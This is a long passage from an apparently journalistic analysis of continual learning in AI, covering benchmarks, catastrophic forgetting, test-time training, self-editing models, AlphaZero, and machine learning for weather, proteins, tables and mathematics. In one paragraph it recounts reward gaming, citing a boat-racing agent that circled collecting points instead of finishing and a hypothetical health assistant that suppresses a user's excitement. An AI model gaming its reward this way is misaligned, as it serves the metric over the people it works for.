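Much of the gap comes from what the learner already knew. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours and can already recognise a cyclist, guess that a ball in the road may have a child behind it, and understand an instructor. If all those hours count, Waymo's cars needed only about nine times as much experience. That ratio understates the gap, because few of the 90,000 hours were relevant to driving and because it leaves out Waymo's maps and simulated driving. But Waymo was also aiming for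 a much safer driver than a teenager who has just passed the test. The comparison shows that people need far less practice at a new task, but not that the brain's learning algorithm is thousands of times better. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world.

A fairer measure would use a task where earlier knowledge helps very little and count the experience each learner needs to reach the same score. If a person needs four games and a program needs 400, the person is 100 times as sample-efficient at that score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) comes close to this by putting agents built on eleven LLMs into unfamiliar games and plotting their scores from episode to episode.

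Narrow systems can already learn from far less experience than they once needed. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched typical human testers on a set of Atari games after two hours of play on each. DeepMind's earlier deep Q-network needed about 500 times as much play to do similarly well. So neural networks can learn from little experience, at least where a program can practise inside a learned model of a simple game.

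### Measuring what a system keeps

A rising score during deployment doesn't prove that a system is learning, since the later tasks may simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start. They calculate

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r_exp and r_fresh are the average scores with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has used 15 of the 60 points available, a gain of 25%.

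In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a product database with deliberately obscure table names. It scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Across the whole benchmark, the best system had a gain of 25.4%. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

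*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses a similar control on five streams of 100 tasks each. Results from the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which lacks such a control, are hard to interpret. The exam consists of 120 "ladders" of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the ladders, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. An agent that couldn't learn but had a 75% chance of passing any assignment it reached would do about as well, clearing about 46% of the assignments and finishing 24% of the ladders. But if later assignments are harder, the real agent may have learned a good deal, so the completion rates alone don't show whether it learned.

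A complete measure also needs a test for forgetting, in which the system repeats some of its earliest tasks at the end.

### Why updating the weights is hard

Training on something new changes weights that older skills depend on. Suppose a tiny model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 1), and it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but its output for the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

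This is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. The weights (3, −1) would handle both cases, and training would find them if it alternated between the old example and the new one. Mixing in old examples, known as replay, is still one of the most reliable remedies, but it requires storing the old data and paying to train on it again.

Forgetting is less severe in large networks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that earlier research exaggerated the problem by training small models on many tasks. In a wider network, different tasks tend to change different weights, and a pretrained network forgets less than one trained from scratch. Developers already put LLMs through several very different stages of training, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

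Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. When researchers trained a network on 2,000 image-recognition tasks in a row, its accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% to 77%. Lecture slides from McGill University (2026) describe a remedy called continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's units. Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer who helped develop it, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by the same ideas, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in this claim because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company formed to build agents that learn this way.

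Continual learning is already useful outside LLMs. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, where new product configurations kept entering production until there were 25. The machines produced too much data to keep, so retraining on everything was often impractical. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is decent evidence for the coexistence claim, though the study used recorded data, and predicting when a machine needs maintenance is far narrower than doing someone's job.

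For an LLM company, cost and control matter as much as forgetting. A company can serve thousands of users with one copy of the weights. If each user had a copy that changed daily, the company would have to store and run every copy separately, and its safety tests would no longer apply to the models people were using.

### What LLM systems do instead

LLM developers mostly store experience as text, in the context window or in saved notes, rather than updating the model's weights. An agent can also search stored documents for the few that seem relevant. The next model may then learn some of what users taught the old one.

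Keeping a model's full history in context works surprisingly well. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% this way and 18.2% with a notepad instead. ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. The notes probably left out details that mattered later.

An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day fills a million-token window in one working week. A longer history also takes more compute to process, so an agent that stays in one job for months will need notes or some change to its weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write better notes by rewarding a model for how well it performs later with its own notes, and penalising their length so that they don't outgrow the context window. Nobody has yet reported testing this scheme, but it is close enough to ordinary reinforcement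 learning that a developer could try it without a new architecture.

Frequent retraining is also practical for some products. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor said it was releasing new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day and using people's reactions to train the next one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model learned quickly from deployment only because Cursor had an enormous number of users and a simple signal, whether they accepted a suggestion.

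### Memories that update while the model runs

Test-time training gives a model a small internal network whose weights go on changing as it reads. Each token produces a key k and a value v, as in attention, and the memory M takes one training step towards returning v when given k:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁), where ℓ(M) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Here ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and θ sets the size of the step. If M is a single matrix, this update is the delta rule described earlier, apart from a constant factor. Layers of this kind in Kimi K3 therefore already learn at run time in a limited sense. Test-time training allows M to be a deeper network, which can store more complicated relationships.

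*Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds two things:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

A token that the memory predicts badly produces a large gradient, so the memory stores surprising tokens more strongly. The momentum term, ηₜSₜ₋₁, carries some of that surprise over to the next few tokens, which may explain the surprising one. The forgetting gate αₜ clears old content. The network learns during ordinary training how to set all three quantities for each token. Attention over a short window handles recent text alongside the memory. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning from recorded data, says that the gate and momentum led to better results than earlier test-time-training layers on language tasks that depend on distant text.

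| Design | Largest language model in the original tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time-training layers (2024) | 1.3 billion parameters | Kept improving with longer contexts, where Mamba levelled off |
| Titans (2025) | 760 million | Beat transformers and recurrent models of similar size on several tests |
| Hope (2025), a successor to Titans | 1.3 billion | Somewhat better than Titans, with memories that update at different speeds |
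| TTT-E2E (2025) | 3 billion | Matched full attention's gains from longer text, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens |

The largest of these models has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so nobody outside the laboratories knows how the designs compare with transformers at full scale. TTT-E2E was also much worse than full attention at finding an exact detail in a long text, as one would expect of a memory that compresses what it reads.

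Independent checks of Titans have had mixed results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce. Its reimplementation did not always beat established models, but adding the memory did improve on attention alone.

A larger problem for the forecast is that these memories usually start afresh with each new text. They reduce the computation needed to use a long context, which is valuable, but a system that forgets everything at the end of each document isn't learning a job. A developer could save the memory and reload it the next day, but the published tests don't address whether it would stay useful after months of such updates.

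### Models that write their own training data

Another approach is to update the main weights using training text that a model has written. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, a model reads a passage, writes out its implications, and trains on what it has written. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing text that leads to better answers after training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 47% of questions about a passage correctly without the passage in view, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

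Researchers at Georgia Tech built a similar system, Synapse, and tested it on fictional events dated 2030 to 2035, such as a World Cup victory for Brazil, so that no model could have seen the answers. Another LLM wrote news articles and questions about the events, and the model being tested trained on them. Inc. Russia reports that a Gemma 3 model then answered 79% of questions correctly, against 54% with one of the best alternative methods, and that the advantage was greatest on questions that required connecting several events. The updated models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and ordinary search did better on these. This suggests using a model's weights for general understanding and a database for looking up exact figures.

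In November 2026, a group from six American universities had a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights directly. The model received graded answers to practice problems and could test each edit before submitting it. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

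Earlier that month, MIT researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra had fixed a known bug in a small language model by adjusting its weights, which sextupled that model's score on a mathematics test. But Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it repaired. Fazl Barez of Oxford, who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

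*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues from such work that continual learning is closer than most people assume, and that AGI may therefore be closer too. The experiments show that a model can learn a lesson by updating its weights. They are much weaker evidence that it can learn thousands in a row, and SEAL's forgetting is evidence against this.

### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind until 2026, thinks human knowledge fundamentally limits the systems built on it. His best evidence is AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go in 2017.

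AlphaZero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each legal move, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then uses these to look ahead, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the actual result, z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

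plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the predicted result, and the second brings the network's first guess closer to what the search found. A better network makes the next search better, so the program keeps producing stronger games to learn from, even though it starts with random weights and no human games.

AlphaZero, which learned only from self-play, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. It later beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6. Its forerunner AlphaGo Zero, which also learned only from self-play, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. That version had started by learning from human games, which had evidently limited its play, or at least had not been necessary.

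AlphaZero's sample efficiency was very poor. It played 44 million games of chess against itself, about 400 times the 110,000 that a grandmaster would play at ten games a day for 30 years. It also learned only during training, and its weights stayed fixed during the match. AlphaZero is therefore a very strong precedent for learning without human data, but almost none for learning from little experience or learning on the job, the two abilities a new employee needs.

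Silver and Sutton's April 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", extends the idea to the rest of the world. They want agents that have months or years of continuous experience, act in the world directly, plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and get their rewards from measurable results rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes Silver's aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge."

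In April, Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reported that David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. By September it had added six "cofounders", several from DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, 2026). It has no product, and Transformer doesn't expect it to have one for quite some time.

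### Why a job is harder to learn than a game

A chess program can simulate the rules perfectly, so playing 44 million games takes only computation. Each game ends within minutes with an undisputed result. Winning is exactly what the programmers wanted. In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, which keeps the task from being hopeless or trivial.

Most work has none of these properties. A manager who changes a hiring process may wait two years to see the effect, and by then the economy has changed too. If each trial took a week, 44 million trials would take about 850,000 years, so the agent needs either a good simulator or a way to learn from far fewer trials. Sutton doubts simulators will be enough. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so the agent has to keep correcting its approximations from real experience.

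A measurable result can also be the wrong one to reward. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate might discourage the user from ever getting excited. Silver and Sutton suggest letting people's feedback adjust which measurements count. That is sensible, but it reintroduces the errors of human judgement that they wanted to escape.

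Learning from a clear reward carries over to mathematics and coding, where LLM developers already use it on models trained on large amounts of human text. Ineffable Intelligence therefore has to show that starting without human data achieves results that starting with it does not. AlphaGo Zero did so in Go, but an agent that began with random actions in an office might never complete a task and so never receive a reward.

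### Whether an imitator can become a continual learner

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that no amount of imitation will produce a system that keeps learning. He imagines training a transformer on a record of a deep Q-network learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, then freezing the transformer's weights and having it continue from there. To imitate the Q-network properly, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of a million more weight updates without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to run them, in which case the original algorithm is doing the learning, not the imitator.

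Some experiments seem to contradict Byrnes. In the discussion of his post, one reader cited a system that had trained on the learning histories of another agent and appeared to improve faster than that agent. Byrnes asked whether the system had ever scored higher than the best play in its training data. The reader checked the graph again and conceded that it did not show this. The system may have improved faster without having learned how to learn, just as someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent may then do it in two because they have learned how to beat that opponent. The reader also cited OmniRL, which trained on randomly generated tasks and adapts to new ones. It is a better counterexample, though its tasks are simple and it does not beat good programs that train on each task separately.

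The more common reply is that an LLM doesn't need to do all its learning in one pass through the network, because it can write down what it finds out and build on those notes later. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which an LLM whose training data contained no linear algebra is given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. But it has only a fixed number of layers in each pass to build up these ideas, and it starts again with the same weights at the next token. Any notes it writes only add to the text it has to understand in this way. A human student couldn't follow the later chapters at first either, but after some weeks of study her brain has changed so that she can.

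His opponent accepts that current models would fail this test. He thinks reinforcement learning could teach a future model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it understands the idea quickly each time it rereads them. The theoretical results described earlier partly support him, because a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can in principle compute anything. Byrnes accepts this but considers it irrelevant to what training will produce in practice.

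Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment. The nearest evidence comes from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences, and the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and others later found that nearly all the benefit of such grammar books comes from the example sentences and very little from the explanations. That fits Byrnes's view fairly well, but learning a language doesn't require building new concepts on top of one another as learning linear algebra does, and these models are now old.

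Frequent retraining is harder for Byrnes to dismiss. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that notes and retrieval, combined with regular training that puts their contents into the weights, may be enough, and that cost is a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the idea. Byrnes agrees that this would count as continual learning, because it changes the model's weights. He predicts that it won't let LLMs invent and absorb useful new concepts, but his argument about imitation doesn't establish that, and he leaves the question outside the scope of his post.

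He may be right about founding a new field of mathematics but wrong about most jobs. In six months, a new accountant mostly learns which client sends late invoices, how the firm wants its reports, and which shortcuts cause trouble. All of this can be written in notes using concepts that an LLM already has. The low gains in Asawa and colleagues' tests show that current systems are still poor even at this, but the problems seem to be failures to record and revise ordinary facts, which developers can train systems to avoid. External memory and retraining will probably be enough for a large share of paid work, but it is unclear whether they will be enough for research that depends on new concepts.

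### What would count as an agent that learns a job

A test should compare an experienced agent with an inexperienced copy of the same agent, so that a strong base model cannot pass without learning:

> By 31 December 2030, will an agent that has spent six months in one job without its developer retraining it make at most half as many errors as a fresh copy, on average across 20 workplaces?

In the last month, both copies do the same 100 new tasks in each workplace. The fresh copy may read everything the employer would give a new employee, but not the experienced agent's notes. The experienced agent also repeats 50 tasks from its first month, and fails if its score on them has dropped by more than five percentage points. It may change its own weights, as long as no engineer helps.

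An agent that learns over six months could still need thousands of corrections, so sample efficiency needs its own threshold. The testers could count the corrections the agent needs to reach a given error rate, and require that it need no more than twice as many as a newly hired person.

They should also record how the agent learned. If a frozen LLM with good notes passes, one of the main arguments for the necessity claim fails. If an agent that passes updates its weights but first learned by predicting text, it is still an LLM by the definitions used here. Most of the mechanisms above would produce an LLM in this sense, and only something like Silver's project would be a successor method.

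Finding a willing developer may be the hardest part. Laboratories now replace their best models every few months, and a customer who can switch to a more capable model has little reason to keep training the old one.

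## Judging progress in scientific prediction and discovery

The best evidence for the coexistence claim comes from weather forecasting and protein shape prediction, because people in both fields already rely on machine learning that is not an LLM. Weather forecasters have decades of measurements and find out within days whether each forecast was right. Biologists who predict protein shapes have a similar archive and a regular blind test. Robots, by contrast, lack data, and an agent learning a job rarely gets a clear score.

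### Forecasting the weather

A conventional weather forecast begins with an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that combines observations with a recent forecast. A supercomputer then takes hours to solve the equations for how air, heat and moisture will move.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a machine-learned system called AIFS alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AIFS takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours ago, and predicts the snapshot six hours ahead. Each snapshot gives temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at 13 levels, plus conditions at the surface, for points about 31 km apart. To forecast ten days ahead, the model repeats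 this step 40 times, using its latest output as input.

Like an LLM, AIFS builds on its own output, but it predicts physical quantities instead of tokens, and its training data contain no text. Training minimises the squared error, so if the true temperature was 20°C, a prediction of 18°C has an error of 4 and a prediction of 19°C has an error of 1. The model first learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. It was then trained to forecast up to 72 hours ahead from its own predictions, which made it better at handling its own small errors. Training took about three days, and a single chip can produce a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes.

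*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS typically makes errors 5–15% smaller than the physics-based model's for forecasts of up to about two weeks. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. ECMWF built both systems, so it has less reason than most developers to overstate the new one's accuracy. It put a second version into service in May, adding waves and snow cover (ECMWF 2026). The new version's errors in wave height are about 10% smaller than those of the newest physics-based model.

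AIFS has taken over only one step of forecasting. It still starts from the physics-based system's analysis, and it learned from a reconstruction that ECMWF made with a physics-based model. This dependence caused trouble in 2026, when ECMWF was about to change how it produced the analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's temperature errors were up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis, so the engineers had to train the second version on examples of that analysis. The physics-based model also works on a 9 km grid, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the model indispensable for fine detail.

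### Record heat and hurricanes

A model trained on past weather has few examples of the rarest events. Studies of how well such models predict extremes have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measure performance differently.

Suppose a heatwave is equally likely to reach 38 or 42 degrees. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting 40, while a single run of a physics-based model will predict something close to 38 or 42. If testers look only at the days that reached 42, a model that always predicts 42 will seem perfect, because they don't count its false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when the scores covered only the records that occurred, but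 the AI models generally did better on measures that also penalised false alarms.

Comparing ensembles, which are sets of many forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome, is fairer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared them on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would be broken. Of the records, 39–45% were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made.

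A standard statistical correction narrows that last gap by reducing the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%. But the correction made the ensemble only 14% better at predicting whether a record would be broken, so WeatherNext 2 kept a real lead. The study covers one year and one kind of extreme.

Hurricanes are a harder test because a forecaster needs both the path and the strength. AIFS predicts their paths better than the physics-based model but tends to underestimate their strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on global weather and on the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind extent were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses data on a 28 km grid, nearly as coarse as AIFS's, so a coarse grid alone can't explain why AIFS underestimates storm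 strength.

The model has also done well in use. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, found that it beat all other computer guidance on both path and strength over the 2025 Atlantic season (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025). Franklin co-authored DeepMind's paper, so his finding isn't fully independent. But in 2026 the centre itself added the model to some of the forecast blends its staff consult. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, still wants specialists to choose among models because, he says, a single model can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

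The 2029 question on coexistence would still not be easy to win, because it requires 20% fewer errors than the best tool of 2026. The usual advantage of AIFS over the physics-based model would fall short of that, and for many purposes the best tool of 2026 is already machine-learned.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape by experiment, researchers purify the protein, get it to form crystals and study the crystals with X-rays.

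AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence of amino acids, along with similar sequences from other organisms, and predicts the position of each atom. The other sequences help because if two distant positions in the chain keep changing together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps a set of numbers for every pair of amino acids and updates them using each pair's relation to a third amino acid, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, uses diffusion to place the atoms and also covers DNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

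The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that earlier programs were up to 60% accurate and AlphaFold 2 almost 90%. More convincing evidence comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published, so no model can pass by remembering the answers. Kryshtafovych and Moult (2025) recall in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that assessors in early rounds asked whether the methods were useful at all. Assessors now mostly ask how close the field is to not needing experiments. Deep learning methods, especially variants of AlphaFold, dominate most categories.

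The strongest claims for a successor come from Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that its system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins bind small molecules. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports that IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of cases unlike anything in its training data, over 26 percentage points more than AlphaFold 3. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to 'solve all disease'*, gives IsoDDE about 76% and AlphaFold 3 48% for predicting where antibodies attach to their targets. These would be large gains, but the company keeps the system private, so other scientists can't reproduce them. Open models such as Boltz-2 roughly match AlphaFold 3.

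The newest blind results are from CASP17, held in Rome in November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, according to Xinhua's *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026). Its system runs several existing kinds of predictor in parallel and picks the best candidate. This is useful progress, but it comes from combining methods rather than finding a new one.

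Data may limit these models more than design does. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and its open counterpart OpenFold3 show a protein paired with another molecule of the relevant kind, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Five drug companies have agreed to train OpenFold3 on their private data without revealing it to one another. The models also predict static structures, while real proteins move about in water. The amount of text available for training affects neither problem.

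A few protein models are harder to classify. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2. The original ESMFold relied on a "protein language model", a transformer that learned by restoring hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. Its training resembles an LLM's, but it can't read or write a sentence, and it isn't an LLM by the definitions used here.

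### Tables of figures

Much of the data people work with is stored in tables, such as records of patients' test results, loan repayments and machine faults. Decision-tree programs such as XGBoost have been the standard way to make predictions from these tables for a decade, and researchers struggled to do better with deep learning.

In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a strong challenger to earlier methods of prediction from tables, in *Nature*. They trained a transformer on more than 100 million artificial tables generated from randomly chosen rules of cause and effect. A hospital could give it a table of past patients with known outcomes, followed by new patients with the outcomes missing. The model fills in the missing outcomes in one pass, without training on the hospital's data. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination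 of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and it doesn't cover the very large tables that many companies have.

An LLM can read a small table too, so it is worth asking why it shouldn't take over this work. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, answer with a quantitative version of the earlier argument that text is a lossy record of the world. Suppose a quantity has m possible values and a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about it. Any model that works only from the description must then be wrong with a probability of at least

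(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

When there are 1,025 possible values and six bits of uncertainty, a model of any size will be wrong at least half the time.

The mathematics is sound, but an LLM agent does not have to work from a description. It can open the table and run XGBoost or TabPFN on it. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that the LLM is then only an interface and another model makes the prediction. All three have a stake in that arrangement because they are affiliated with a company that has built such a system. Still, their reply supports the coexistence claim, because there would be no prediction without the other model.

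### Attention outside language

Several of these systems go beyond language but still use transformers. The core of AIFS is a 16-layer transformer in which each point on a coarser grid attends to nearby points. TabPFN uses attention across both the rows and the columns of a table. AlphaFold 2 and 3 also use attention, and according to seongokryu's *Protein AI part9 where is the field heading*, every major model of the AlphaFold 3 type since 2024 is built around a version of the same core. One of them, SeedFold, uses linear attention, and a variant called Pairmixer uses none.

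Transformers' success at forecasting storms shows that they can be useful without text, but it isn't evidence that they will be replaced. If LLMs stalled because good text had run out, a model that learns from satellite and weather station data could keep improving.

### Whether language models only recombine

People use a weather model to answer a question they have already posed. Discovery can also mean finding an idea that nobody had, and this kind of discovery bears on whether systems beyond LLMs are necessary. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, thinks LLMs can't find such ideas alone. He told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, which always has some small holes however tightly one weaves it. In his view, a trained LLM can recombine what it has stored, but people keep revising their concepts, which is how they arrived at ideas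 such as number and entropy.

"Recombining" known material can produce new knowledge. Every step of a mathematical proof applies a known rule to statements already established, yet the proof can show something nobody knew. Cao's argument is more plausible for new concepts than for new results, and new concepts are much harder to test for.

His remedy is a neurosymbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit rules or structured facts. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is an example. To prove a theorem about a triangle, its rule-based engine works out everything that follows from the given facts. If that isn't enough, a small transformer suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the transformer's suggestions. The transformer makes guesses that are hard to write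 rules for, and the rules ensure that a wrong guess can't produce a false proof.

Rules can also help in simpler ways. An early version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall. ECMWF added a final layer that sets negative amounts to zero and caps the rain from convection, the rising air that produces showers, at the total rainfall. Rainfall forecasts improved substantially.

Unreasonable Labs has so far offered weaker evidence. The company says an engineer asked its neurosymbolic system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a successful layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got files for a similar design. They admit they aren't qualified to judge the engineering, and nobody printed both designs and compared them. But scientists had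 been publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so the example can't show that the system went beyond what an LLM could find in its training data.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

The largest body of evidence against the recombination view comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that it turned to this kind of evaluation because its existing mathematics benchmarks no longer distinguished between models. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems, although a family may not correspond to a single problem. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

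IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. A month before that release, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow always stay smooth. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said the model took 88 hours to find the solution and that formal checking took another 17.

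It is unclear how many of OpenAI's math results will prove correct. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 more. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

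*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Those results deserve far more confidence than the rest. If even a tenth of them turn out to be new and worth knowing, an LLM will have done original mathematics on a scale that no one would have expected from the recombination view, although it will still have been answering questions that people had asked.

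### Telling a discovery from a retrieval

A system can correctly answer a problem listed as open without discovering anything, because the solution may already be published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. It had worked as a very good search tool but had not produced any new solutions.

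In January 2026, by contrast, GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, solved Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done so more or less on their own. People who searched the literature found no earlier solution, but they found similar results proved by similar methods. The solution seems to be a real but modest discovery, and it is also exactly what a system skilled at recombining existing work would produce.

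The first check is therefore to search the literature for related methods as well as the exact result. A search can miss work that was never published. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Two mathematicians who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, have raised a similar objection to the Navier–Stokes claim. They accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026).

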